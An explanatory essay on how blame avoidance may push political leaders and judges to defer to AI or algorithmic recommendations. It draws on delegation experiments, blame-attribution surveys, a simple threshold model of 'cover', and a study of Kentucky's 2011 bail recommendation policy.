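# Blame avoidance as a political incentive to defer to AI recommendations

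## What is blame avoidance, and why would it affect how leaders take advice?

Blame avoidance means choosing actions, words or procedures to reduce the blame one will receive if something goes wrong. Political scientists use it to explain much ordinary government behaviour, such as how ministers cut benefits and why they appoint inquiries. It can also affect how leaders treat advice, including advice from software. Suppose a president's military staff run an AI system that recommends an immediate strike on a neighbour's missile site because an attack looks likely. The president doubts it. But if the president refuses and an attack follows, the public will learn that the government ignored a warning, and the refusal will look reckless. If the president orders the strike and the missiles turn out to have been on a routine exercise, the president can at least say that any responsible leader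 would have acted on that advice.

Cover is the reduction in blame that a decision-maker gets, or expects to get, from having followed a recommendation. Experiments conflict on whether voters accept this excuse, but the president has to choose before finding out, so the incentive to follow the recommendation comes from the cover the president expects.

### Why blame weighs more than credit

In *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986), the political scientist Kent Weaver argued that politicians' first priority is to avoid blame for unpopular actions, ahead of claiming credit for popular ones. He attributed this to voters' negativity bias, meaning that they are more sensitive to real or potential losses than to gains.

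Suppose a policy will either help the country or harm it by the same amount, and voters react twice as strongly to the harm (a ratio chosen only for illustration). If both outcomes are equally likely, the policy is neutral for the country on average, but the politician who adopts it can expect a net political loss (half of 1, minus half of 2, is −0.5). The politician breaks even only if the chance of success is two in three. A policy whose chance of success is between a half and two thirds is therefore good for the country on average but bad for the politician who adopts it.

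Weaver argues that politicians trying to avoid blame keep awkward choices off the agenda, look for scapegoats, leave hard decisions to others, or abandon a losing side for a popular one. They also give up discretion, even when keeping it would give them valuable chances to claim credit. This is surprising because we usually think of politicians as wanting more power to decide. A minister who lets a formula settle a question gives up the credit for settling it well, but can say that the choice was never the minister's to make. A leader who treats an AI recommendation as practically binding also gives up credit in exchange for protection from blame.

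The theory holds that politicians' desire to avoid blame tends to outweigh their desire to claim credit. Christopher Hood, the scholar who has done most to classify blame avoidance, accepts that politicians also claim credit, according to an LSE review of his work. Voters also don't always punish more than they reward. Governments that cut pensions and unemployment benefits have lost support, but governments that expanded them have gained about as much, so a bias in how people perceive losses may not fully affect how they vote. The asymmetry may well be stronger for decisions about war, because everyone can see an attack that happens, while a leader who rightly held back can only point out that nothing happened.

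### What leaders say, who decides, and which rules they follow

Hood's *The Blame Game* distinguishes three kinds of blame-avoidance strategy: presentational, agency and policy. An earlier paper, *Fighting Fires in Testing Times* (Hood, Jennings and colleagues, 2007), briefly defines each.

Presentational strategies work on public perception, through spin, excuses or justifications. In August 2000 the Scottish Qualifications Authority, which ran the country's school-leaving exams, issued a press release claiming that it had successfully delivered the results. At a press conference the same day it announced that results for 1,200 candidates were missing. (The authority later put the number of pupils with inaccurate or incomplete results at 16,700.)

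Agency strategies change who formally decides. In a review of *The Blame Game*, Brendan Boerbaitz gives the example of an agency director who, after a failure, hands some of their responsibilities to an ad hoc advisory board.

An officeholder using a policy strategy adopts rules or procedures that remove discretion or attract little criticism. For example, a benefits officer who follows a fixed checklist for every applicant can answer a complaint by producing the checklist. Hartmann and Wenzelburger (2021), in *Uncertainty, risk and the use of algorithms in policy decisions*, point out that Hood included "formulae, algorithms, computer programs" in this category. They add that an algorithm goes further than an ordinary rulebook because its score already indicates which decision to take.

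Following an algorithm can serve all three purposes. If the president in the example has made it standing practice to run every strike decision through the system, the president can point to a procedure. Part of the judgement has moved to the people who designed, bought and operate the software. When questioned, the president can answer that "we acted on the best analysis available". The agency part fits least well, because software holds no office and nobody can vote it out or make it resign. Blame can only be shifted to a contractor, a general or a ministry.

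Hood and colleagues note that agency and policy strategies can deflect blame only if they are in place before a failure, whereas officeholders can still try presentational strategies once the trouble has started. A leader who rejects a recommendation cannot change that decision afterwards, so the incentive to defer applies when the leader is deciding and does not yet know whether the advice is right.

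It is less clear whether any of this works. Hood and colleagues followed about 100 days of newspaper blame in the Scottish case and a similar English one from 2002. In both, government ministers took two to three weeks to fully admit the problem and their responsibility for it. The results led the researchers to question how well presentational strategies manage blame, and whether delegation protects ministers from criticism over operational failures. Officials can still act on the belief that they will be protected from blame, even if that belief turns out to be false.

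### Predictions and recommendations

An AI decision-support system is software that gives predictions or recommendations to a person who keeps the formal power to decide. Armed forces have used simpler versions since the 1970s. According to *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026), these systems combine intelligence from many sources into a picture of the situation, and can then generate and rank possible courses of action. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in *Artificial intelligence in military decision making* (2024), says their output can cover whom or what to attack, and where, when and how. In a later submission to the United Nations, the ICRC stresses that the law binds the humans who use such a system, not the system itself. The president therefore remains legally answerable, however detailed the advice.

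"There is a 70 per cent chance of an attack" is a prediction. To turn it into a recommendation such as "Strike now", somebody has to decide how bad each possible mistake would be. Assume for simplicity that a strike would entirely prevent a real attack and do no other harm, and count the harm of the attack as 1. If a needless strike would also do a harm of 1, striking is the better choice, because it carries an expected harm of 0.3, compared with 0.7 for holding back. If a needless strike would start a war three times as harmful as the attack, the expected harm of striking rises to 0.9, and the president should hold back even though the prediction is still 70 per cent.

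Albright (2025) explains in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* that a recommendation depends on a value judgment about which action each prediction calls for, so the same prediction can lead to many different recommendations. A president who follows a recommendation to "strike now" may be adopting a designer's view of how bad a needless war would be, without having seen that view.

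The distinction between a recommendation and a probability also matters for blame, because a leader can be blamed for going against a recommendation. A bare probability leaves the leader more room to decide, though perhaps not much more. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, observe that a doctor may read a high risk score as an implicit recommendation to run a test. After a missile attack, reporters would probably read a forecast of "70 per cent" in much the same way.

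Albright found a real setting in which the effect of a recommendation can be separated from the effect of the risk score behind it. Judges in Kentucky were already receiving a risk score for each arrested person. The Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides? How algorithms and humans interact in judges' decisions about bail* reproduces the scoring, in which 0 to 5 points meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate, and 14 to 24 high. In June 2011 a new policy added a recommendation that judges should not require money bail from people at low or moderate risk. The method of calculating risk stayed the same, but lenient bail decisions rose by 30 to 40 per cent in cases near the line between moderate and high risk. That estimate accounts for the policy also requiring judges to consider the scores, which they had previously used in only about 80 per cent of cases. Lenient bail also rose by about 15 percentage points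 for people who faced misdemeanour charges and had no risk factors, even though a judge hardly needed a score to see that their risk was low.

### Cover, habit or trust

Deference means following a recommendation without judging for oneself that it is right. When the president orders the strike, observers see the order but not the reason for it, which could be any of several quite different ones.

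The president may have followed the recommendation because it offered protection from blame, while doubting that it was right. This is strategic deference, a deliberate choice. It differs from automation bias, where the president mistakenly accepts the machine's output too readily, either from trusting it too much or from not checking it. *Computer Says No (2021)*, a paper on algorithms and responsibility in organisations, describes the typical case of automation bias as one in which the system gives incorrect advice and the person neither questions it nor looks for more information.

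Or the president may have good grounds to think that the system judges such situations better than people do, and trust of that kind doesn't need correcting. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90 per cent of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10 per cent beat it on both accuracy and fairness, and were more likely to use relevant information of their own. A judge who knew this and had no special information would be right to follow the algorithm. Such trust is harder to establish in the president's case, because warnings of surprise attack don't produce thousands of outcomes to check the system against, as bail courts do.

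McLaughlin and Spiess distinguish two effects of advice: it can change what a person believes, or it can increase or reduce the downside of deviating from it. Automation bias and well-founded trust both work through belief, while strategic deference works through the downside of deviating. Researchers can therefore tell these motives apart only when something changes either the belief or the downside, but not both.

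| What changes | A leader seeking cover | A leader with automation bias | A leader with well-founded trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody else will ever learn what the system recommended | Goes back to personal judgement | Still follows | Still follows |
| The leader privately learns that the system does badly in cases like this one | Still follows | May still follow, out of habit | Stops following |
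| The leader gets more time and help to check the advice | May find the flaw and follow anyway | Catches more errors and overrides more | Changes little |

People will mix these motives, and a leader who wants to avoid blame has some reason not to look for flaws. The tests are still usable, and researchers have come close to running some of them on judges.

Kentucky comes closest to changing only what judges stand to lose from a mistake, because it introduced the recommendation without changing the risk calculation. Kentucky is also informative because judges moved towards release once the recommendation favoured it, even though release is the politically riskier choice. Albright attributes this to reduced liability, since whoever designed the recommendation takes some of the blame if a released defendant commits a crime. But Albright infers this from the bail decisions and did not measure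 blame. Some judges may have thought it proper to respect a new state policy. McLaughlin and Spiess offer loss aversion as another possibility. People may regret an error more when following the advice would have prevented it, even if nobody else finds out. A judge avoiding that regret would behave like one avoiding public blame, unless the recommendation were kept secret from the public.

Elections change how closely the public watches judges. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges up for re-election were much more likely to follow an algorithm's recommendation to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their release decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards, and rates of pretrial misconduct barely changed. A political motive seems likely, because the judges' trust in the algorithm is unlikely to have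 risen just before the vote and fallen soon after. But detention also looks tough on crime, so these judges might have detained the same people without an algorithm's recommendation.

Hartmann and Wenzelburger interviewed criminal justice officials in Eau Claire County, Wisconsin, where courts use a risk-scoring program called COMPAS. The officials praised it for reducing uncertainty and did not mention protection from blame. This surprised the researchers, who concede that people may not have wanted to admit it. But one practitioner said that a judge's first question about a plea agreement is now "Was a COMPAS done?", and that a lawyer who says no had better have a reason. This suggests that people must justify skipping the procedure, whatever they think of the score. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments (2025)*, a study of how judges use such scores, also treats them partly as a way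 for judges to manage their own legitimacy under legal, bureaucratic and political pressure.

Heads of government make far fewer decisions than bail judges, and no one can randomise the advice they receive. Boerbaitz sees only two ways to show that an act was motivated by blame avoidance, which are exposing the real motive or guessing at it from the consequences. Exposing a president's motive would take something like a diary entry or a minute, written before the outcome was known, that records both the doubt and the wish for protection. A memoir is much weaker evidence, because a leader writing about a strike that went wrong can also avoid blame by claiming to have had doubts.

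## Does handing a decision to someone else reduce blame?

A president's private motives are hard to establish, but researchers can test directly whether delegating a decision protects the person who delegates it. The idea is at least as old as Machiavelli, who advised princes to leave unpopular measures to others and grant favours themselves. Bartling and Fischbacher believed their experiment in *Shifting the Blame* (2012) was the first to measure cleanly how much blame moves to a delegate and whether people delegate for that reason.

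### An unfair split of money

In an experiment in Zurich, students in anonymous groups of four divided 20 points, each worth about $2.40. One player, the chooser, could pick a fair split, with 5 points for everyone, or an unfair one, with 9 points each for the chooser and a second player and 1 point each for the other two, the receivers. The chooser could also hand the decision to the second player, who had to pick one of the same two splits. This delegate had no special skill or information and earned exactly what the chooser earned. The researchers removed the usual reasons for delegating to test whether people would delegate to escape punishment.

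One receiver, picked at random, could then give up 1 point to take up to 7 points from the other players. The researchers treated these deductions as a measure of whom the receivers held responsible. Every receiver had to commit in advance to a punishment for each possible course of events, so the same people judged both direct and delegated decisions.

When the chooser picked the unfair split directly, receivers took an average of 4.27 points from the chooser and 0.75 from the second player. When the chooser delegated and the delegate picked the unfair split, receivers took 1.31 from the chooser and 3.96 from the delegate. Delegating cut the chooser's punishment by about 70 per cent, although the receivers were just as badly off. The two players together lost about as much in both cases (5.02 and 5.27 points), so the receivers shifted punishment to the delegate rather than punishing less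 overall.

Choosers could also expect more points from delegating than from deciding themselves. Since 40 per cent of delegates picked the unfair split, a chooser who delegated could expect 0.4 × (9 − 1.31) + 0.6 × (5 − 0.24) = 5.93 points, where 0.24 is the punishment choosers received when the delegate was fair. Choosers who decided themselves could expect 4.80 points from the fair split and 4.73 from the unfair one.

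Many choosers behaved as if they expected delegating to reduce their punishment. When receivers could punish, 56 per cent of choosers delegated, compared with 17 per cent when receivers could not. When other students played the game for ten rounds in changing groups, delegation rose from 53 per cent in the first five rounds to 66 per cent in the last five, and receivers did not learn to punish delegating choosers more.

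Bartling and Fischbacher explain the pattern with a measure of responsibility. Observers start with an estimate of how likely the unfair split is. Each player's move may raise that probability, which reaches 1 once the split has happened. A player's responsibility is their share of the total rise. Suppose observers start at 0.3 and think a delegate would pick the unfair split with probability 0.4. The chooser who delegates adds 0.1 and the delegate who picks the unfair split adds 0.6, so the chooser bears one seventh of the responsibility. This measure accounted for 42 per cent of the variation in punishment, compared with 21 per cent for a measure based only on how unequal the outcome was and 29 per cent for one based on how unkind each player's intention was.

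The measure also assigns no one any responsibility if the bad outcome never happens, and the receivers' punishments nearly matched this. They took 1.31 points from a chooser whose delegate was unfair and only 0.24 from one whose delegate was fair, although both choosers had done the same thing.

The sums were small, and the receivers were punishing greed. A leader whose strike goes wrong has more often made a mistake than acted out of greed, and people may judge mistakes differently. The experiment is good evidence that blame can move to a delegate, but we can't use it to estimate how much would move after a military disaster.

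### Feeling less responsible

People may also delegate to spare their own conscience. In three laboratory experiments reported in *Self-Interest through Delegation* (Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, 2010), participants repeatedly either decided how much money to share with a recipient or hired an agent to decide for them. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases close to nothing.

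Bartling and Fischbacher attribute this result to responsibility diffusion, in which each person's responsibility weakens when several people contribute to a decision. The person who hires the agent feels less responsible because someone else chose the amount, while the agent feels they are only carrying out orders. The recipient can then get less than either would have been comfortable giving alone.

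Something similar may explain why 17 per cent of the Zurich choosers (only six of 35) delegated when nobody could punish them. They could have guaranteed themselves 9 points by picking the unfair split, so delegating only added a risk of getting 5. Bartling and Fischbacher suggest that these choosers wanted the money without thinking of themselves as greedy. A leader could likewise want someone else to make a terrible decision even if the public would never find out who made it.

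### Politicians and public services

Voters judging a politician know much less than the receivers in Zurich did, and the politician rarely gives up all influence over the result. James, Jilke and colleagues (2016), in *Citizens' Blame of Politicians for Public Service Failure*, asked 1,000 people in England to imagine living in Normaltown, where local politicians used taxes to fund street maintenance. Everyone saw photographs of hazardous road surfaces. They then read a randomly assigned version of information from the local government's website and rated how much the politicians were to blame, from 0 to 100.

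Average blame was 75.4 when people had no information about who managed the work, 76.4 when a unit inside the local government managed it, 77.9 when a private company did, and 80.6 when the politicians did so themselves. Only two of these differences were statistically reliable. Politicians who managed the work themselves got about 5 points more blame than when people had no information about who managed it, and about 4 points more than when the in-house unit did.

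Delegation spared politicians the extra blame that came with hands-on management, but it did not reduce blame below the level people assigned when they knew nothing about who was managing the service. James and colleagues conclude that an in-house unit protects politicians and a private contractor does not. That conclusion is stronger than their results support because, as they acknowledge in a note, the reductions in blame for the unit and the contractor did not differ reliably.

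The effect is also much smaller than in Zurich, where delegating reduced blame by about 70 per cent rather than 5. This is probably because people who delegated in Zurich had no further part in the outcome, whereas Normaltown's politicians still funded the service and had chosen who would run it. James and colleagues argue that even a modest reduction in blame could help politicians, since people usually have to be very dissatisfied before they complain or cast a protest vote. But they did not measure whether the reduction affected votes.

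Later work has not settled which arrangements protect politicians. *A cross-cultural replication of “citizens' blame of politicians for public service failure”* (2025), with 3,600 participants, found that contracting out to a private company reduced blame, though typically by less in Hong Kong and South Korea than in the original Western setting. Lee and Kim (2024), in *Where Do Citizens Place Blame for Service Delivery Failure?*, found that more than 1,500 Americans tended to blame public actors less when a partnership with private firms had delivered the failed service. One possible explanation is that politicians seem to have less control when there is a private provider or a longer chain of command, but Marvel and Girth (2016) found only mixed support for it. Delegation probably gives politicians modest protection when a service fails, and the amount depends on the place and on who takes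 over.

Politicians also have to decide whom to hold responsible, and they look beyond the people most directly involved. In *The politics of distributing blame and credit*, Schönhage, Bækgaard and Geys (2023) told 1,073 Norwegian local politicians that schools in their municipality were doing either better or worse than those in comparable neighbouring municipalities, then asked what best explained the result. Respondents could pick several answers, and 86 per cent picked school staff, 61 per cent parents, 44 per cent higher levels of government and 37 per cent the local governing majority.

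Naming school staff as responsible for poor results is weak evidence of blame-shifting. The politicians named staff even more often when results were good, which is the opposite of what blame-shifting predicts, and teachers do affect how pupils perform. The politicians' treatment of higher levels of government was a clearer sign of blame-shifting. Politicians whose party was in opposition nationally held those levels more responsible for poor results than for good ones, while politicians whose party was in the national government did the reverse. Members of the local governing majority named themselves more often than opposition politicians named them, even when results were poor.

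Schönhage and colleagues also reminded half of the politicians that school results influence how people vote. This reminder should have increased blame-shifting if fear of voters drives it, but it did not change how the politicians treated school staff. The survey was anonymous, so the politicians had little to gain from a convenient answer, and they might be less generous to teachers at a press conference. Still, the results suggest that politicians prefer to blame people whose loss of standing does not hurt them. A president might find it easy to blame advisers appointed by a rival, and much harder to blame a general or a software program that the president had praised.

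### When the blame stays put

Shifting blame works less well when the decision passes to something that cannot take responsibility. Bartling and Fischbacher ran a version in which the chooser could hand the decision to a computerised die, which picked the unfair split 40 per cent of the time. In another version, the chooser could no longer pick the unfair split directly and had to either be fair or delegate to the second player. These are the average deductions after an unfair split:

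| How the unfair split came about | Points taken from the chooser | Points taken from the second player |
|---|---|---|
| The chooser picked it | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| The chooser delegated and the second player picked it | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| The chooser could only be fair or delegate, and the second player picked it | 1.53 | 2.85 |
| The chooser handed the decision to the die | 2.98 | 0.68 |

Receivers took more than twice as much from choosers who had used the die as from those who had used a human delegate. The die still gave some protection, because receivers in that version took even more, 4.64 points, from choosers who had picked the unfair split themselves.

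A human intermediary can shield someone from blame even when the intermediary has no choice to make. Bartling and Fischbacher describe an experiment by Coffman (2011) in which one player could take $10 from an intermediary, who then had nothing left to share with a recipient. An observer punished this player less than one who had withheld the money from the recipient directly. The observer could not punish the intermediary, so some of the blame here disappeared instead of moving to someone else.

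Garofalo and Rott, in *Shifting blame?*, found the opposite for spokespeople, who announce a decision without having made it. When there was room to shift blame, recipients punished both the decision-maker and the spokesperson more often and more heavily if the spokesperson announced an unfair split. Garofalo and Rott attribute the extra punishment to how the spokespeople delivered the news rather than to resentment of an attempt to shift blame, so a better spokesperson might have avoided it.

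Other evidence suggests that suspicion alone does little to increase blame. In the Zurich version where the chooser could only pick the fair split or delegate, delegating looked like a way of getting the unfair split through someone else, since anyone who wanted the fair split could have picked it. Yet receivers took 1.53 points from choosers who delegated, not reliably more than the usual 1.31. They did take less from the delegates.

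Delegation can also backfire with voters. In *Bank-Supervision in the EU and Blame Attribution in Germany*, Sadeh, Bitton and colleagues (2025) showed 1,724 people in Germany pairs of imaginary parties. They randomly varied whether taxpayers had just bailed out a bank and how much control the European Union, rather than the national government, had over bank supervision. A bailout reduced support for governing parties by between 12 and 18 per cent. The loss was larger when the EU was in charge, although the researchers had expected it to be smaller.

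The researchers chose Germany as a country where blame-shifting was especially unlikely to work, partly because it already had an independent bank regulator, so other countries may differ. The damage was worst for governments opposed to European integration, which could lose more than half of their vote. Perhaps voters blamed the government for letting the EU take charge, and found this hardest to forgive in a party that claimed to distrust the EU, but the experiment did not test that explanation. If it is right, a government that gave a disastrous AI system a large role in its decisions could similarly be blamed for having trusted it.

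### A delegate decides, an adviser recommends

In Bartling and Fischbacher's Zurich experiment, a chooser who delegated lost all control over the split. A president who receives a recommendation keeps control, and afterwards everyone knows who gave the order. This president is closer to a chooser who picks the unfair split after the second player suggests it, a case the experiment did not test. Bartling and Fischbacher do suggest that firms may hire management consultants partly to shift blame, since the consultants' advice often leads directly to unpopular decisions. But they offer this only as an illustration.

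On their measure of responsibility, which they did not apply to advice, advice may protect a leader most when observers expect the leader to follow it. Suppose observers first put the chance of a strike at 50 per cent, and a human adviser then recommends one. If leaders almost always follow such advice, observers may now put the chance at 90 per cent. The president's order adds only the last 10 of the 50 points needed to reach certainty, so the president bears a fifth of the responsibility. If leaders often ignore such advice, the recommendation might raise the chance only to 60 per cent, and the president would bear four fifths.

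The measure assigns no responsibility to chance. If observers see an AI system as more like the die than like the second player, the president bears all the responsibility, unless observers also blame the people who built or operated the system. Only experiments with algorithms can show whether people see AI systems as more like the die or the second player.

Advice might also protect a leader in a way that delegation does not, because it gives the leader a reason for the decision as well as someone to share the blame. A president who rejects advice may have ignored a warning, which a Zurich chooser who kept the decision had not done.

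## How does a recommendation give a decision-maker cover?

Advice can reduce the blame for following it and increase the blame for rejecting it. A simple model shows how strongly these two effects could influence a leader who doubts the advice.

### When doubtful advice is worth following

Suppose the president must either follow a recommendation to strike or override it, and that one of these choices will turn out to be right. Let q be the president's own estimate of the probability that the recommendation is right. A right decision brings no blame. A wrong decision brings blame F if the president followed the recommendation and O if the president overrode it.

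Following is wrong with probability 1 − q, so its expected blame is (1 − q) × F. Overriding is wrong with probability q, so its expected blame is q × O. A president who wants only to minimise blame follows the recommendation when (1 − q) × F is less than q × O, which rearranges to:

q > F/(F + O)

If either mistake brings 12 units of blame, the threshold is 12/24, or 0.5, so the president follows advice that is more likely right than wrong, as someone with no interest in blame might also do. Suppose instead that a mistake brings only 4 units of blame if the president was following the recommendation. The threshold falls to 4/16, or 0.25. A president who thinks the advice is 70 per cent likely to be wrong will still follow it, because the expected blame is 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 for following it and 0.3 × 12 = 3.6 for overriding it.

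Most leaders also care about the harm itself. If the harm from each mistake counts for 8 units on top of the blame, the threshold becomes 12/32, or 0.375. The president now overrides advice that is 70 per cent likely to be wrong, but still follows advice that is 60 per cent likely to be wrong. Caring more about the harm brings the threshold closer to 0.5, but it never reaches 0.5 as long as F is smaller than O. Even if the harm counts for 80 units, the threshold is about 0.48.

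If a needless strike would do 24 units of harm and a missed attack 8, a president who cared only about harm would strike only if q, the probability that the advice to strike is right, were above 24/32, or 0.75. For a president who also expected blame of 4 for wrongly following the advice and 12 for wrongly overriding it, the threshold would fall to 28/48, or about 0.58. That president would strike on advice that seemed 70 per cent likely to be right, although holding back would do less expected harm. Cover can therefore lead to a bad decision even when the leader thinks the advice is probably correct.

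Raising O has the same effect on the threshold as lowering F. If following brings no protection (F = 12) but the public triples the blame for a mistaken override (O = 36), the threshold is again 0.25. The two changes differ in whether the president would want a recommendation at all. Without one, a president who thought a strike 30 per cent likely to be right would hold back, with an expected blame of 3.6. A recommendation to strike that lowers F reduces the expected blame to 2.8, so the president has a reason to ask for one. A recommendation to strike that raises O increases it to at least 8.4, so the president would prefer not to receive one.

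If the public instead blamed leaders more for following a machine than for overriding it, say 18 units compared with 12, the threshold would rise to 0.6 and the president would reject some advice that was probably right.

### Mistakes that nobody can prove

Decision-makers get little blame for a mistake that nobody can prove. Everyone can see that a release went badly if the defendant then commits a crime, but a defendant who is detained can't show that he would have stayed out of trouble. In *Who decides?*, McKay (2025) points out that lenders are in the same position, because nobody learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid the loan. McLaughlin and Spiess add the example of a hiring manager who turns down a good candidate. They also note that a doctor who orders an unnecessary test may annoy an insurer but is unlikely to face a malpractice suit.

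We can include this in the model by multiplying the blame for each mistake by the probability that it comes to light. Suppose everyone would notice an attack that the president had failed to prevent, but critics could prove that a strike was needless only one time in three, because the strike destroyed the missiles. With 12 units of blame for a proven mistake, a needless strike then carries an expected blame of only 4. These are the thresholds for following each recommendation:

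| What the system recommends | If following gives no cover | If following cuts blame to a third |
|---|---|---|
| Strike | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Hold back | 0.75 | 0.50 |

Without cover, the president strikes whenever a strike seems more than 25 per cent likely to be right, whichever option the system recommends. Cover worsens this bias toward striking when the system recommends a strike, because the president would then follow the advice even if it seemed almost 90 per cent likely to be wrong. When the system recommends holding back, cover exactly cancels the bias. So cover may improve decisions if it protects leaders who choose the option they would otherwise be too afraid to take.

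The one-in-three figure is a guess, and the bias could be in the opposite direction. A needless strike that started a long war would be hard to hide, and journalists or a later government might find records showing that the missiles were only part of an exercise.

### When overriding carries a penalty

In McLaughlin and Spiess's fuller model, a designer creates an algorithm that recommends either a safe or a risky action, and a person then chooses between them. For a judge, jailing a defendant is the safe action and releasing them is the risky one. If c₁ is the loss from jailing someone who would have behaved well and c₂ is the loss from releasing someone who offends, a judge who weighs only these losses releases a defendant when the chance of an offence is at most c₁/(c₁ + c₂). If c₁ is 1 and c₂ is 3, the cutoff is 25 per cent.

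The judge and the algorithm each have information that the other lacks, so a recommendation to jail someone can reasonably raise the judge's estimate of the risk. McLaughlin and Spiess then add a personal cost, Δ, which the judge bears only if they override the algorithm and are wrong. When the algorithm recommends jail, this cost lowers the cutoff for release to c₁/(c₁ + c₂ + Δ). If Δ is 6, the cutoff falls from 25 to 10 per cent. A judge who has already taken the recommendation into account and puts the risk at 15 per cent will now jail the defendant.

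This is the same formula as F/(F + O), with F equal to c₁ and O equal to c₂ + Δ. McLaughlin and Spiess model a penalty for overriding a recommendation, whereas the president in the earlier example got a discount for following one. They suggest the penalty could come from audits, lawsuits or public backlash. For instance, people who assess judges' written opinions are not supposed to consider how a case turned out, but they usually know the outcome, and it may affect how they see a judge's reasons for departing from a recommendation.

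Loss aversion could create the same penalty. If a loss hurts twice as much as an equal gain pleases, Δ equals c₂, and the judge acts as if wrongly releasing someone were twice as bad when it goes against advice.

McLaughlin and Spiess prove that a larger penalty makes people follow recommendations more often, and that with a very large one they override only when they are practically certain. This wastes what the person knows and the algorithm doesn't. In one of their examples, the judge and the algorithm each receive a random number between 0 and 1, and the defendant will offend if the two numbers add up to at least 1. The judge sees only the first number, and the algorithm recommends jail if the second is above 0.5. If both mistakes are equally costly, the model gives these error rates:

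| How the judge decides | Share of cases decided wrongly |
|---|---|
| Alone, without a recommendation | 25% |
| Combining the recommendation with the judge's own number | 12.5% |
| Never overriding a recommendation to jail | About 19% |
| Never overriding any recommendation | 25% |

A judge who never overrides the algorithm loses the whole benefit of its advice. If the algorithm has much poorer information than the judge and the penalty for overriding it is large, the judge would make better decisions with no recommendation. McLaughlin and Spiess therefore consider whether designers should sometimes withhold recommendations.

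The blame for overriding a recommendation matters most in uncertain cases, where any choice could easily be wrong. It has no effect on a person who is sure of the answer. Warnings of a surprise attack are often uncertain, so a president may be especially sensitive to this blame when deciding whether to override one.

In another version of the model, overriding a recommendation carries a penalty even when the override turns out to be right. People may then follow a recommendation they know is wrong. A president could face such a penalty if news of the override leaked and critics attacked it before anyone knew the outcome.

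The main model assumes that, apart from the penalty, the decision-maker and the designer care equally about each mistake. McLaughlin and Spiess note that if the two differ, pressure to follow recommendations could improve decisions by bringing them closer to what the designer wants. Kentucky legislators wanted judges to release more people before trial, and their reform let Albright test the effect of a recommendation.

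### A new recommendation with the same risk scores

Albright analysed about 131,000 Kentucky cases from March 2011 to June 2013. Within a day of someone being booked into jail, a court officer phoned a judge and described the person and the alleged offence, and the judge decided on bail within minutes. The officer could also tell the judge whether the person's risk was low, moderate or high, based on a score from twelve yes-or-no questions. Facing a new charge while another case was pending added 7 points, more than any other answer. Judges heard the risk level but not the score.

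The recommendation introduced in June 2011 came from a law meant to reduce the number of people in jail. It favoured "lenient bail", meaning release without posting money, for anyone at low or moderate risk. There was no recommendation for high-risk cases. A judge could override the recommendation by giving the officer a reason, which could be as short as "flight risk".

The state recommended lenient bail for scores below 14, which covered about 90 per cent of cases. Judges had been granting lenient bail in only 32 per cent, and to match that rate the state would have had to recommend it only for scores below 4.

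Albright's model assumes that the judges want to protect their reputations. Requiring money bail is the safer choice for them. If the defendant pays, gets out and commits a crime, the judge looks right to have been strict. If the defendant stays in jail, nobody can tell whether that was necessary. A judge therefore requires money bail when the expected harm to the judge (probability times severity) is smaller from detention than from misconduct after lenient bail. A lenient recommendation could change the decision by making such misconduct less damaging to the judge.

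If recommendations affect judges only by giving them information about risk, the new law should have changed nothing, because the risk levels were already available. But lenient bail should have become more common for people at low and moderate risk if recommendations make a mistake less damaging to the judge. Albright tested these predictions with two comparisons.

Lenient bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 31 per cent, among low- and moderate-risk defendants, who received the recommendation. There was no similar rise among high-risk defendants, who did not receive it, so a general shift towards leniency is an unlikely explanation.

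The second comparison looked at cases close to the line between moderate and high risk. Someone with 13 points is very similar to someone with 14, but only the person with 13 points received the lenient recommendation. After the law took effect, people just below the line were 12.7 percentage points more likely to receive lenient bail than people just above it. Part of this gap arose because the judge also heard "moderate" instead of "high", and because people just above the line were more likely to have a felony conviction. Both differences existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 percentage points, and subtracting that earlier gap leaves 6.2 percentage points. Since 16 per cent of people with 14 points received lenient bail, this is an increase of about 40 per cent.

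Part of this increase could still reflect judges hearing risk levels they had not used before, because the law made officers discuss them. Albright estimates that judges had already used the levels in about 80 per cent of cases. This estimate comes from the line between low and moderate risk, where the recommendation was the same on both sides. Crossing that line changed the chance of lenient bail by 7.9 percentage points before the law, which is about 80 per cent of the 9.9-point change after it. Allowing for the other 20 per cent of cases puts the effect of the recommendation between 4.6 and 6.2 points, a rise of 30 to 40 per cent.

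Those figures come from the April 2025 version of the paper. Albright put the increase at 50 per cent in a March 2024 draft and at 40 per cent in another version. In every version, Albright found that the recommendation had an effect, but the exact size of that effect is less certain. The scoring method had changed in March 2011, so Albright had less than three months of comparable cases from before the law.

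### Were the judges looking for cover?

Albright's explanation is that the recommendation reduced judges' liability, and she told McKay that some of the blame may now go to the legislature. Her supporting examples, however, come from outside the jurisdiction she studied. New York judges routinely said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to, which was an attempt to lower the blame for following (F). In Milwaukee, the district attorney faced calls for removal after a man released on low bail killed six people. Critics raised the blame for overriding (O) by complaining, in part, that the bail did not fit the man's risk assessment.

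Several other explanations are possible. One is that the same law required police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences, which could have changed who came before the judges. Albright therefore excluded those offences.

Judges may also have learned something from the recommendation. They knew that a moderate-risk defendant was riskier than a low-risk one, but not how likely either was to offend. When the state recommended releasing both, some judges may have concluded that "moderate" meant a smaller risk than they had thought. That change in belief could explain more lenient bail without any need for cover. The rise in lenient bail among people with misdemeanour charges and no risk factors counts against this explanation, since judges had little to learn about them. But 66 per cent of those people were already getting lenient bail, and they were very different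 from defendants near the line between moderate and high risk, about whom judges could still have learned something.

A sense of legal duty is harder to rule out. Albright calls the new policy a recommendation, but under a Kentucky statute, *Pretrial release and bail options* (2011), a court "shall" release people at low or moderate risk without requiring money up front. A more general statute, *Release on personal recognizance or unsecured bail bond* (2011), already required courts to release people this way, though, unless the judge used discretion to decide that they might not appear for trial.

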